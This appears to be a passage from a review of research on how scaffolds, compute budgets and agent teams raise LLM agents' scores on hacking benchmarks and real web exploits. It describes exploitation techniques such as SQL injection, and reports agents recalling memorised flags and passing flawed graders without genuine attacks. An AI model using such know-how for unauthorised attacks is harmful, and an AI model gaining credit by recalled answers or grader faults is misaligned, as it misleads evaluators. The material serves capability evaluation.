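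Turtayev and colleagues never used o1-preview to choose the commands in the ReAct scaffold, so their results can't show whether a stronger model gains less from it. In the basic loop, o1-preview left only 36 tasks unsolved, so it couldn't have matched GPT-4o's gain of 45. To eliminate about three-quarters of its failures, as GPT-4o did, it would have had to solve 76 or 77 tasks in total.

ReAct also doesn't account for the whole 45-task gain, although Turtayev and colleagues call it their most significant improvement. Plan&Solve already had the first four changes and solved 56 tasks. If it ran on GPT-4o, those changes and a plan account for 30 of the 45 tasks, and switching from Plan&Solve to ReAct accounts for the other 15. ReAct may not outperform Plan&Solve elsewhere. In the GPT-3.5 tests by Yang and colleagues, ReAct scored 58.7% on database queries, compared with 49.1% for Plan&Solve,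 but scored 7.5 points lower than Plan&Solve on shell tasks.

### Changing one part at a time

Turtayev and colleagues then took their best agent, which had solved 81 tasks in five attempts, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Tasks solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini chooses the commands, not GPT-4o | 71 | 10 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns, not 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
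| No added programs or packages | 78 | 3 |
| 10 seconds per command, not 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan, not o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Using a smaller model caused the largest loss, but even GPT-4o-mini solved 71 tasks in this scaffold, while GPT-4 had solved 53 in the basic loop with twice as many attempts. Structured output, which only helps the model write commands in a form the software can run, mattered more than any other part of the scaffold. Formatting had also limited the original study, where Yang and colleagues couldn't evaluate GPT-3.5 and two open models because the models' replies didn't consistently contain usable code. The smaller losses are less certain, because the paper reports no repeat runs of these variants and chance could easily move a score by two or three tasks.

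The separate losses from removing structured output, the extra turns, the plan, the added programs and the longer time limit add up to 21 tasks. But the full agent solved 38 more tasks than GPT-4o did in the basic loop with ten attempts. One reason for the gap is that Turtayev and colleagues never tested removing the full history or the ReAct thoughts.

Parts of a scaffold can also substitute for each other. If a program is missing, for example, the model may be able to write a few lines of Python that do the same job. When either of two parts is enough to solve a task, the agent fails only if both are removed, so the losses from removing each one separately add up to less than the loss from removing both. When parts depend on each other, the separate losses add up to more than the joint loss. Thirty turns are probably of little use to an agent that can see only its last five commands, so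 removing either the turns or the memory would lose much of the benefit of both.

Repeated attempts also hide some of the loss from removing a part. If the removal lowers the chance of solving a task from 60% to 40% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts falls only from 99% to 92%. An ablation with a single attempt would have shown larger effects for tasks like this. Extra attempts helped GPT-4o less in the better scaffold. Going from one attempt to ten gained it 17 tasks in the basic loop, while going from one to five gained it 5 with ReAct.

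### Whether the models remembered the flags

Solutions to picoCTF tasks are public, so a model may have seen the flags in training. Turtayev and colleagues began to suspect this when their scores far exceeded earlier ones from fairly similar agents. A GPT-3.5 Turbo agent also sometimes produced flags from unrelated tasks when it was stuck. In one case, an agent used a web address from a different task and returned that task's flag.

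To test for memorisation, Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns. It got nine right. Seven of them took only one or two turns, which the researchers took as a sign that these tasks were simple. Two of the nine tasks are identical, so the agent obtained eight different flags. If the final agent solved all nine tasks, excluding them would change its score from 81 of 85 to 72 of 76, which is still 95%.

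This doesn't rule out a larger effect. A model might recall a flag only after seeing the task's files, or it might recall the method from a published solution but not the flag. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the test, which might explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini, but they believed the gains from better scaffolding were real. The comparison within GPT-4o partly supports them, since the model had the same training in both scaffolds. But a remembered solution is useful only if the agent can carry it out, so a better scaffold could also raise the score by helping the agent use solutions the model had memorized.

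*Reveree* (2026), a study of reverse-engineering agents, describes a stricter test in which models received only a task's description, without files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, while GPT-5 and Codex reproduced none. The study's percentages fit a set of 27 tasks, so 7.4% is probably two flags. Opus 4.7 got 25.9% at least partly right, but four consecutive matching characters were enough for a partial match. A model could sometimes guess that many, because picoCTF flags often spell out a phrase related to the task. On NYU CTF Bench, no model reproduced a whole flag, and at most 3.3% of answers matched partially.

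### How agents obtained their flags in 2026

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench and two other collections. Every model used the D-CIPHER scaffold, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Two language models labelled each step of every run, and the team used the labels to check whether the agent had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that it wasn't.

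The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the record showed a working attack. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its reasoning without running anything, and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The agent came across most of these (151) without having to attack anything, and only 17 came from memory or from looking up a solution.

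When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an executed attack, scores on InterCode-CTF fell by an average of 29.8 points, the most of any collection. The smallest drop was 11.4 points. For the median model, 64% of the recovered flags met this standard. The other 36% shouldn't all count as cheating, because a model can deserve credit for decoding a short message in its reasoning. Solutions to easy tasks are also hard to classify. One InterCode-CTF task asks the player to find the flag in a file without running it, and GPT-4 did this in 2023 by searching the file for the text that begins every flag. This was legitimate, but it looks much like stumbling on an exposed flag. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell the difference on trivial challenges.

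Some flags on this test didn't come from hacking. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and read its help text, but the download failed repeatedly and the files on its machine were empty. The model then described the challenge as well known and produced the correct flag from its reasoning. Turtayev and colleagues excluded twelve tasks that needed unavailable internet resources. If such tasks stay in the test, an agent with no connection can solve them only by remembering or guessing the flag.

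A scaffold that lets an agent explore more could help it find more exposed flags, which would raise its score without showing more hacking ability. Milner and colleagues ran every model in the same scaffold, so their data can't show how much of the uplift in earlier studies came from finding exposed flags.

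## More attempts, longer runs and self-revised prompts: the Princeton experiment

Palisade's researchers improved their InterCode-CTF agent by hand, reading its logs and fixing whatever had gone wrong. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an agent could improve without that kind of help. The group, most of whom worked at Princeton University, used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small model that anyone can download and retrain, with an existing scaffold, the NYU CTF Agent. They gave the agent no outside knowledge or help from a stronger model, only the record of its own runs and a check on whether each flag it submitted was correct.

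They dropped ten broken tasks from InterCode-CTF and split the other 90 into 54 for developing improvements and 36 for testing them. Then they tried five changes:

- Repeated attempts: the agent starts a task again from scratch until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. This changes only the budget.
- More turns: each attempt can run for longer. This also changes only the budget.
- Prompt revision: after a failed attempt, the same model reads the record and writes a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt, so this changes both the scaffold and the budget.
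- Self-training: the agent works through the 54 development tasks once, and the researchers train the model on its 33 successful runs. This changes the model.
- Workflow revision: the model rewrites the code that controls each turn of the agent, guided by earlier versions and their scores on the development tasks. This changes the scaffold, although the new code can call the model several times per turn and so may use more tokens as well.

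An attacker would pay for self-training and workflow revision before an attack, and for the other three during it.

### What 8 GPU-hours bought

With 20 turns and one attempt, the original agent had a success rate of 58% on the test tasks, or about 21 of 36. Wei and colleagues then set a budget of 8 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Those 8 hours cost less than $36 at Amazon's prices and covered the whole test set, at about a dollar per task. The best method, prompt revision, raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline. That is a rise of at least 23 percentage points, to 29 or more of the 36 tasks.

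The paper's failure counts allow a rough comparison of the five changes. The table gives the average number of test tasks left unsolved.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten plain attempts | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts with prompt revision | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| 30 turns, not 20 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Self-training, five passes over the data | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Workflow revision, two rounds | 16.2 | 13.2 |

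Ten plain attempts solved 29.0 tasks, and ten attempts with revised prompts solved 29.3. More attempts can therefore achieve nearly all of the headline gain without any change to the model or scaffold. Workflow revision, which changes the scaffold, produced the largest gain in single-attempt success, at three tasks.

The two starting figures, 15.1 and 16.2, are for the same unmodified agent, so a difference of about one task is within the noise. This makes the smaller effects and the self-training result hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues conclude from their pass@k curves that five passes of training helped on the test tasks, but their failure counts show no improvement. Ten passes doubled the number of tasks on which the agent got stuck repeating itself, probably because the training had made its output less varied.

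### Why prompt revision beat plain repetition

An agent starting a fresh attempt remembers nothing of the last one and can repeat the mistake that made it fail, but a revised prompt can include a warning. With a revised prompt, the agent solved 31% of the tasks on its second try that it had failed on its first, compared with 24% when it simply repeated the attempt. This advantage didn't grow with more tries, as prompt revision led by 0.9 of a task after five and by 0.3 after ten.

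Revision is less clearly the better use of compute. Wei and colleagues rank it first at 8 GPU-hours, but they also estimate that this budget covers 33 plain attempts and at most 15 with revision. They report failure counts only up to ten attempts for each method. If plain repetition kept improving at its last measured rate, 11 or 12 plain attempts would match ten with revision and use roughly half the compute.

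### Why the gains diminish

Repeated attempts gain less and less because, as on Cybench, the easy tasks fall first. If the agent had a 58% chance on every task, two attempts would leave about 6 of the 36 unsolved and four would leave about 1, but the real figures were 11.5 and 9.4. Wei and colleagues describe the resulting curve with a formula from earlier work on repeated sampling,

pass@k ≈ exp(*a* *k*^−*b*),

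where *a* is negative. (They give *b* as negative too, but success rises with *k* only if *b* is positive.) Setting *a* = −0.54 and *b* = 0.40 matches their results for one and ten attempts, and predicts 75% for five, which is what they measured. In this fit the second attempt adds about 8 points and the tenth less than 1.

Longer runs stopped helping for other reasons. On InterCode-CTF, the single-attempt score stopped rising at 40 turns. In one run with a limit of 60, the agent began repeating the same output at turn 5 and continued until the end. On the harder NYU CTF Bench, raising the limit from 10 turns to 30 cut the number of tasks that failed for lack of turns from 131 to 73. But failures from badly formatted output rose from 14 to 61, and failures from an overfull context window from 13 to 32, so the agent solved only about two more tasks out of 200. The model couldn't use the extra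 turns because the scaffold couldn't trim its history. Long runs also take a lot of compute, because the model processes a growing history at every turn. Wei and colleagues estimate that 8 GPU-hours is enough for 33 attempts of 20 turns but only 5 of 50.

Workflow revision was noisy because its only feedback was a success rate on 54 tasks. If each task had an independent 60% chance of success, an average over five runs would have a standard error of about 3 points, so two equally good workflows could easily score 4 points apart. (The true error is somewhat smaller, because some tasks always succeed or always fail.) The score also didn't show the model which part of its new code helped. Each round used about 2 GPU-hours, so the compute budget allowed only three. The gain came largely from better formatting, as did much of Palisade's. The average number of tasks lost to badly formatted output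 fell from 2.9 to zero.

### The success signal

All of these methods except longer runs rely on knowing whether an attempt worked. An attacker making repeated attempts needs this to decide when to stop and which answer to keep. Self-training uses it to select the runs to learn from, and workflow revision uses it to rank versions. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits methods that depend on this knowledge unusually well, because success is normally obvious: the attacker gains access or reads data that should be hidden.

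Sometimes an agent can find out for itself whether its answer is right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI let models resubmit answers, with and without feedback on whether each one was right (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On expert-knowledge questions, which the models answered without tools, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line, it added 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on success. One plausible reason is that an agent with a command line can test its own work. McFadyen and colleagues didn't make this comparison for hacking tasks, where the agents always learned whether they had succeeded.

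### Targets that change after a failure

Even a perfect signal is of little use if the first failure spoils the target. Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if the attacker can't return it to its starting condition. Their examples include a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords and a website that blocks an address after a suspicious database query. A program that the attacker has copied to their own machine can be restarted as often as they like. (McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" differently, for any test in which the agent's changes persist during a run, even if the evaluators reset everything afterwards.)

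If a target locks after one failure, repeated attempts don't help, so the relevant score for the original agent is its pass@1 of 58%, not its pass@10 of 81%. The attacker can raise that score only by preparing in advance. Extra turns may still help within the single attempt, but the agent can't undo a bad step.

Attackers have two ways around this. They can study the target, build a copy and practise on it, which is how Wei and colleagues imagine an attacker obtaining development tasks. They can also spread their attempts over many targets. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, distinguishes attackers who will take any victim from those who need a particular one. The first kind can tolerate a low success rate if attempts are cheap. For the second kind, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or permanently close off that route,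 so the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than their price.

Irregular measures the first situation by expected cost per success, the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. One frontier model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. A network challenge was solved in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. These figures could be far off, since 4.16% is what a single success in 24 runs would give.

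### How far the result carries over

The 40% figure comes from a small model on an easy test, where a stronger model would have less room to improve. On harder tests, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder solved few tasks. With 20 turns per run, it solved an average of 6.5 of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench and 2.6 of the 40 in Cybench. With 30 turns, it averaged 6.8 and 2.5. Wei and colleagues report that repeated attempts raised its scores on those tests too, but the scores were very low to begin with. Their confidence intervals also reflect only variation between runs, so they don't show how the result would change with a different set of 36 tasks.

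MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that extra computing at run time helps smaller models more on easy tasks and larger models more on hard, long ones. If so, testing a small model on school-level puzzles favoured Wei and colleagues' methods, and the results are a poor guide to how much frontier models gain on difficult targets. Their broader claim, that a score at one fixed budget can understate what an attacker could achieve, needed testing on stronger models.

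### Larger budgets for frontier models

UK AISI and Irregular tested larger budgets in a joint study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI published in March 2026. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released before November 2025 and those released during that month both gained from the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual allowance. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so the number of tokens needed for each further point grows exponentially. Even so, the average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10.

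These runs depended on compaction, a small addition to the scaffold that removes one of the obstacles to Qwen's longer runs. All the models used the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the newer models' larger gains came from the models themselves. AISI says it can't determine precisely how much the models and the scaffold each contributed.

Irregular's earlier *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the company's hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. The models and the scaffolds changed together, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the scaffolds.

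McFadyen and colleagues later analysed ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, on 71 of UK AISI's hacking tasks with five runs each. All ten were still gaining at 50 million tokens, though the bar for this was low. A model counted as still gaining if its success rate rose by at least one point per tenfold increase in budget between 25 million and 50 million tokens. With 355 runs per model, two successes in that range would be enough. The finding rules out a completely flat curve for any model, but it doesn't show that all ten had much left to gain. Not all kinds of work respond this way to larger budgets. On a software-engineering test, nearly doubling the usual budget added 0.3 points, and on a medical test every model levelled off within the usual budget.

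The token budget also affects estimates of how difficult a task the best models can handle. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) uses an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models on hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The newest models kept improving beyond 100 million tokens. AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens even in the successful run that uses the fewest, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

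As the limit rises, the number of tokens used per success falls at first, because more runs finish. It later rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. Once the number starts to rise, an attacker does better to abandon the run and start a new one, if the target allows another attempt.

### Where the gains stopped in July 2026

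Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured the same effect in dollars in *Beyond Success Rate*. They ran current models on 39 Cybench tasks, three times each, in a ReAct scaffold with compaction and a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They then went back through the records and counted only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
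|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 42% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 | 30% |

GPT-5.5 gained far fewer points than the other two models, mostly because it had little left to solve. The extra budget still removed 30% of its remaining failures, though that figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for its gain runs from 0 to 6 points. Most models stopped gaining after about 50 tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash kept finding solutions past 800 calls, which fit within the budget because its tokens are cheap. These results don't conflict with UK AISI's, since $2.10 is a small budget compared with UK AISI's average of $10 and the best models are close to saturating Cybench.

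Refusals distorted several scores in the same study. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored zero, a score that reflects the developer's safeguards rather than the model's hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and scored 9.4%, although it solved all 11 runs it didn't refuse. Its cost of $0.42 per solved task made it look like the cheapest model in the comparison, because a refusal costs almost nothing. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 39 runs and solved 77 of the other 78.

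Sol succeeded in every run it didn't refuse, but leaving refusals out of the calculation would overstate its ability. When the researchers ran it again after OpenAI had verified their account, it solved 87.2%. Terra rose from 65.8% to 85.5%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute these changes to verification alone, since the runs were about two weeks apart and OpenAI may have altered its systems in between. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had refused only 10 runs the first time, dropped from 79.5% to 72.6%.

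## A planner directing specialist agents: the zero-day study of 2024

Repeated attempts and longer runs help less when an agent keeps trying the same kind of attack. In 2024 a group at the University of Illinois saw GPT-4 do this and built a team of agents to prevent it. A planner decided where to look, and each specialist tried to exploit one class of flaw.

### GPT-4 with and without a description of the flaw

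The problem appeared in the group's earlier study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). One-day vulnerabilities are flaws that are public but not yet patched everywhere. The group collected 15 in real software, 14 of them from the CVE database, a public catalogue of security flaws. They ran GPT-4 in a ReAct loop of only 91 lines of code, with a browser, a terminal, web search, file editing and a code interpreter. When the agent could read the flaw's description, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts, and 40% of single attempts succeeded. Without descriptions, it exploited one (7%).

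Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but finding them wasn't the only obstacle. Without descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 identified the correct one in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. With descriptions, it had failed on only two of the 15, so it was capable of exploiting at least three of the five. A description therefore seems to do more than identify the flaw. It may name the vulnerable page, and it confirms that the attack is worth pursuing. Since the agent could search the web, a description may also have led it to published write-ups.

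Another possible reason, based on the agent's records, is that without a description it typically listed several kinds of attack, chose one and tried variations on it without going back to the others. It took an average of 21 actions, compared with 24 when it had a description, although the task was much harder without one. Fang and colleagues suspected that the context window was part of the problem and suggested adding a planner and sub-agents.

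### How HPTSA works

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, put this suggestion into practice. Their scaffold, HPTSA, is named for its hierarchical planning and task-specific agents. It works in four steps:

1. The planner explores the website and decides which pages to attack and what kinds of flaw to look for.
2. It sends instructions to a team manager, which chooses a specialist.
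3. The specialist tries its own class of flaw, without having to consider any others.
4. The manager reads the results, then reruns the specialist with more detailed instructions or chooses a different one.

Four of the six specialists each handle one type of attack. The first covers SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. The second covers cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers, and the third covers cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. The fourth tries to inject commands into the templates a server uses to build pages. The fifth specialist runs a vulnerability scanner called ZAP, and the sixth is a generalist. Each has a browser, a terminal, file tools and five or six documents on its subject. The SQL specialist also has sqlmap, a program that automates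 SQL injection.

In one published run, the target was a content-management system with two flaws from the benchmark. The manager started the cross-site scripting specialist three times. The first run stopped early, the second exploited a flaw that wasn't in the benchmark, and the third exploited one that was. The SQL specialist then failed three times but explored the administration page in the process. The request-forgery specialist received narrower instructions to focus on that page, and its first run exploited the other benchmark flaw. Fang and colleagues had used this flaw as their example of a single agent failing to change course, so the team of agents was tested partly on a failure its designers already knew about.

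### Results on 14 flaws

The benchmark has 14 flaws in open-source web software, four of which also appeared in the one-day study. Of the 14, four are critical, three high and seven medium in severity. HPTSA with GPT-4 exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. It exploited none when Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen 2.5 72B replaced GPT-4. These figures come from the paper's later revision.

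The headline gain of "up to 4.3×" is HPTSA's improvement over the one-day agent without vulnerability descriptions, on single attempts. With five attempts, which Zhu and colleagues call their primary measure, the gain is 2.0×. When the one-day agent had descriptions, it still beat HPTSA by a factor of 1.8. Two open-source scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited nothing.

The paper gives these results as percentages and ratios. If each version made five attempts at each flaw, they closely match the following counts.

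| Version, all with GPT-4 and no descriptions | Successful runs, of 70 | Flaws exploited, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 13 | 6 |
| Team without the documents | 6 | 5 |
| Team with a generic agent in place of the specialists | 6 | 3 |
| Single agent | 3 | 3 |
| Specialists chosen at random, with no planner or manager | 1 | 1 |

The team exploited six of the 14 flaws, a success rate with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 71%. It exploited three more flaws than the single agent, which is weak evidence that it can exploit a wider range of flaws. Even if the team exploited every flaw that the single agent did, an exact paired test gives *p* = 0.25. The difference in successful runs, 13 to 3, gives a *p* of about 0.015 if all runs are independent. But the 13 successes come from only six flaws, and five runs on one flaw provide less evidence than one run on each of five flaws would.

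Zhu and colleagues define a zero-day vulnerability as one unknown to whoever runs the system, but all 14 flaws in the test had public CVE entries. They were new only to the agents, which received no description of them and used a model whose training data ended before the flaws became public. The researchers had exploited each flaw by hand before including it, and they gave the agents details such as a user account where an attack needed one. The test therefore measures whether an agent can rediscover a flaw in software known to have one. Searching software that may have no exploitable flaw is harder, because the agent can't tell whether to keep looking.

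### Which part of the team made the difference

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the specialists, the documents and the hierarchy are all necessary. Removing any one of them cut the number of successful runs by more than half, but each removal changed several things at once.

Choosing specialists at random reduced the team's successes more than any other change, leaving it with fewer than a single agent. A specialist in the wrong class of flaw is probably worse than a generalist, so the choice matters. But random choice is easy for a planner to beat, and a fixed rule, such as running every specialist on every page, would have been a harder test. The random version may also have started fewer specialists per attempt, in which case it had a smaller budget as well as no planning.

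No ablation isolates the effect of giving each specialist a fresh context. The closest is the version with a generic agent, which kept the planner and manager and could still start new runs. It exploited three flaws, the same number as the single agent, but succeeded in six runs instead of three. Planning, fresh contexts and extra tries may have made the agent more consistent without letting it exploit more flaws, though these counts are too small to be sure.

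Expert knowledge seems to account for much of the rest. Without the documents, the team had seven fewer successful runs but exploited only one fewer flaw. With the specialists replaced, it exploited three fewer flaws, but that change may also have removed sqlmap and the tailored prompts. The specialists also suited this benchmark, since Zhu and colleagues label nine of the 14 flaws as SQL injection, cross-site scripting or request forgery. The same specialists might help less on a different mix of flaws.

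The effect of extra attempts is harder to separate out, because one attempt by the team contains many smaller ones; the published run included nine specialist runs. The team exploited an average of 2.6 flaws in one pass through the benchmark, nearly as many as the three that the single agent exploited across five passes.

The team looks better on cost: a team run cost $4.39, not much more than the $3.52 for a single-agent run in the one-day study. But HPTSA also strips images, styling and other clutter from each web page before the model reads it, which could be done for a single agent too. Long inputs, including whole web pages, made up most of the single agent's cost. To isolate the value of the team, Zhu and colleagues would have had to give a single agent the same stripped pages, documents and tools, and as many fresh starts as the same budget allowed.

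Planning also can't make up for information that the website doesn't contain. The team of agents never exploited a flaw in alf.io, a ticketing system, because no page mentioned the vulnerable address. In the one-day study, the 91-line agent had exploited the same flaw when given a description of it.

### Single agents and teams on CVE-Bench

In *CVE-Bench* (2025), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues tested a similar team on 40 web flaws rated critical. An agent could succeed through any of eight kinds of attack, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator, and software checked the result. They compared three scaffolds with GPT-4o, each limited to 30 iterations per task: the Cybench agent, the agent team, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose single agent that criticises its own reasoning before each step.

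With five attempts, AutoGPT did best, scoring 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. But the paper's introduction gives 13% as the team's score with descriptions, so the size of AutoGPT's lead is unclear. The Cybench agent did much worse than either. Zhu and colleagues say this is because it was designed for tasks with a clear target, while these websites required more exploration.

Thirty iterations did not give every agent the same budget. The team used about 630,000 input tokens per task, against roughly 140,000 for the Cybench agent and 280,000 to 340,000 for AutoGPT. It cost $1.70 per task, compared with $0.80 to $1.00 for AutoGPT. Zhu and colleagues had also given the team's SQL specialist sqlmap, which automates attacks that read a database. Without descriptions, such attacks made up 68% of the team's successes and none of AutoGPT's. Tools therefore probably explain some of the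 team's lead over the Cybench agent.

One of the team's successful runs shows that bad supervision can waste attempts. The SQL specialist used sqlmap to confirm a flaw, but the supervisor then told it to write an attack without sqlmap. Twelve attempts failed before the supervisor changed its instructions and sqlmap extracted the data.

The scores may be too high. *CyberEvolver* (2026) cites a later audit that found faults in the benchmark's grading. In one kind of attack, the agent had to make the target website contact another server, but it could pass by contacting that server itself. A later version of the benchmark fixed this.

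### How splitting the work helps and hurts

*D-CIPHER*, the multi-agent scaffold that leaves out interactive tools, tests planning more directly. Its planner can explore but has no tools for creating files or decompiling programs, so it has to delegate most of the work. Each executor starts with a fresh history, works on one task and returns a summary. All the agents on a challenge share a budget of $3. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system solved 38 of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, compared with 28 when a single executor worked alone. With GPT-4o, the figures were 21 and 18.

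Removing the planner also changed more than planning. An executor's context includes its earlier reasoning but only its last five actions and their results, which suits a short task but not a whole challenge. Without the planner, no agent had a full history of the work. The lone executor could take at most 100 turns, whereas a planner could start several executors with 100 turns each. For solved tasks, the average cost with Claude was $0.52 with the planner and $0.36 without it.

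Adding another agent didn't always help. D-CIPHER normally starts with an auto-prompter, an agent that explores the challenge and writes the planner's instructions. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 44 tasks instead of 38. In one case, the auto-prompter misread a decoy and sent the other agents after the wrong variables. An early mistake can do more damage in a team because the later agents see the conclusion without the evidence behind it.

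Splitting the work among agents hurt in one challenge and helped in another. In the first, the team, running on GPT-4o, had to decrypt a set of files. Each new executor re-examined the files the previous one had read, and executors also printed large files that filled their contexts. The team failed, while EnIGMA, working as a single agent, kept improving one script until it worked. In the second, the team, running on Claude, had to recover a program's password check. Its executors analysed the program in stages, the planner passed their findings along, and the last executor wrote a working attack. EnIGMA guessed at flags and never completed the analysis.

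Splitting work among agents keeps irrelevant output out of each agent's context, but the other agents never see anything left out of a summary. It works best when a task has separable parts with short results. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) tested ways to reduce this loss, including a memory that all agents can read and structured messages between them. Some later scaffolds on Cybench let agents share findings directly, and ARTEMIS has a supervisor that directs sub-agents on a live network.

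### Tests with similar budgets

The most controlled comparison is *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026). David and Gervais built 20 small targets, each with one planted flaw, and tested five arrangements of agents with three models, both with and without access to the source code. Each arrangement had 120 runs, with the same prompts, tools and budget limit per run throughout.

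| Arrangement | Flaws confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents working independently | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Central planner and specialist | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Planner plus a second branch | 51.7% | $0.155 |

Three copies of the agent working separately were the only arrangement that clearly beat a single agent. The scaffold kept the best of their results, much as it would with three attempts. The three copies also spent about three times as much per run, because the budget was a limit and not a fixed amount. They beat the single agent by 20 points without source code, when there was more to explore, and by 7 points with it.

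The central planner did worst. It listed several possible flaws but sent only the first to a specialist, so a wrong first guess ended the run. The single agent worked through its whole list until an attack succeeded. HPTSA's manager can also try another specialist after a failure, so this result is evidence only against planners that commit too early. David and Gervais also cite work by Tran and Kiela, outside security, in which some apparent gains from multiple agents disappeared when all systems had the same number of thinking tokens.

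Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found that splitting the work among several agents made GPT-5 more reliable but didn't increase the number of challenges it could solve. They used 30 web challenges from XBOW, a company that builds automated hacking systems, and allowed up to 50 steps per run. One version had a single agent, the second added an evaluator that could reject a proposed action, and the third also added a planner. Each version solved 19 challenges at least once in three runs. Successful runs rose from 45 of 90 with the single agent to 50 with the evaluator and 53 with the planner as well, while the average cost fell from $0.90 to $0.64 and then $0.59.

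The planner saved money mainly on challenges the agent couldn't solve. A lone agent kept trying plausible but irrelevant ideas, while the team usually gave up sooner. However, each run took nearly three times as long, because the planner and evaluator added work even to easy challenges. The rise from 45 to 53 successful runs is small enough to be due to chance.

Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 19 challenges with only one run each. It could start sub-agents but rarely did. This shows that a strong agent could match the specialised team without dividing up the work, but not that its scaffold was better, because the model differed. Changing the model had a much larger effect than adding agents, as the single agent solved only 9 challenges with GPT-4.1.

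### Failures that tools fix and failures that need planning

Deng, Liu and colleagues, who had earlier created PentestGPT, an assistant for human penetration testers, studied why such systems fail. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), they tested five scaffolds and examined 200 failed runs. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or the knowledge to use it, or it misread the output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but managed the work badly, for example by forgetting a password it had found, committing too early to one approach, or exploring without ever attacking.

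In longer attacks, more of the failures were of the second kind, which better tools don't fix. On all 104 XBOW challenges, which usually take one to three steps, better tools fixed 68% of failures. On GOAD, a simulated Windows company network with five target machines, where attacks take five to ten steps, better tools fixed 21%.

Deng and colleagues also found that scaffolds differed less in performance with better models. On XBOW, the five scaffolds scored from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 12 points to 9. Deng and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about half, which is true if the gap is measured as a percentage of the lowest score. The three multi-agent scaffolds scored higher than the other two with both models, but they also used different tools and prompts.

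For their new system, PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues chose a single agent. Its planner keeps a tree of possible attacks outside the model's context and estimates the difficulty of each branch as

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*).

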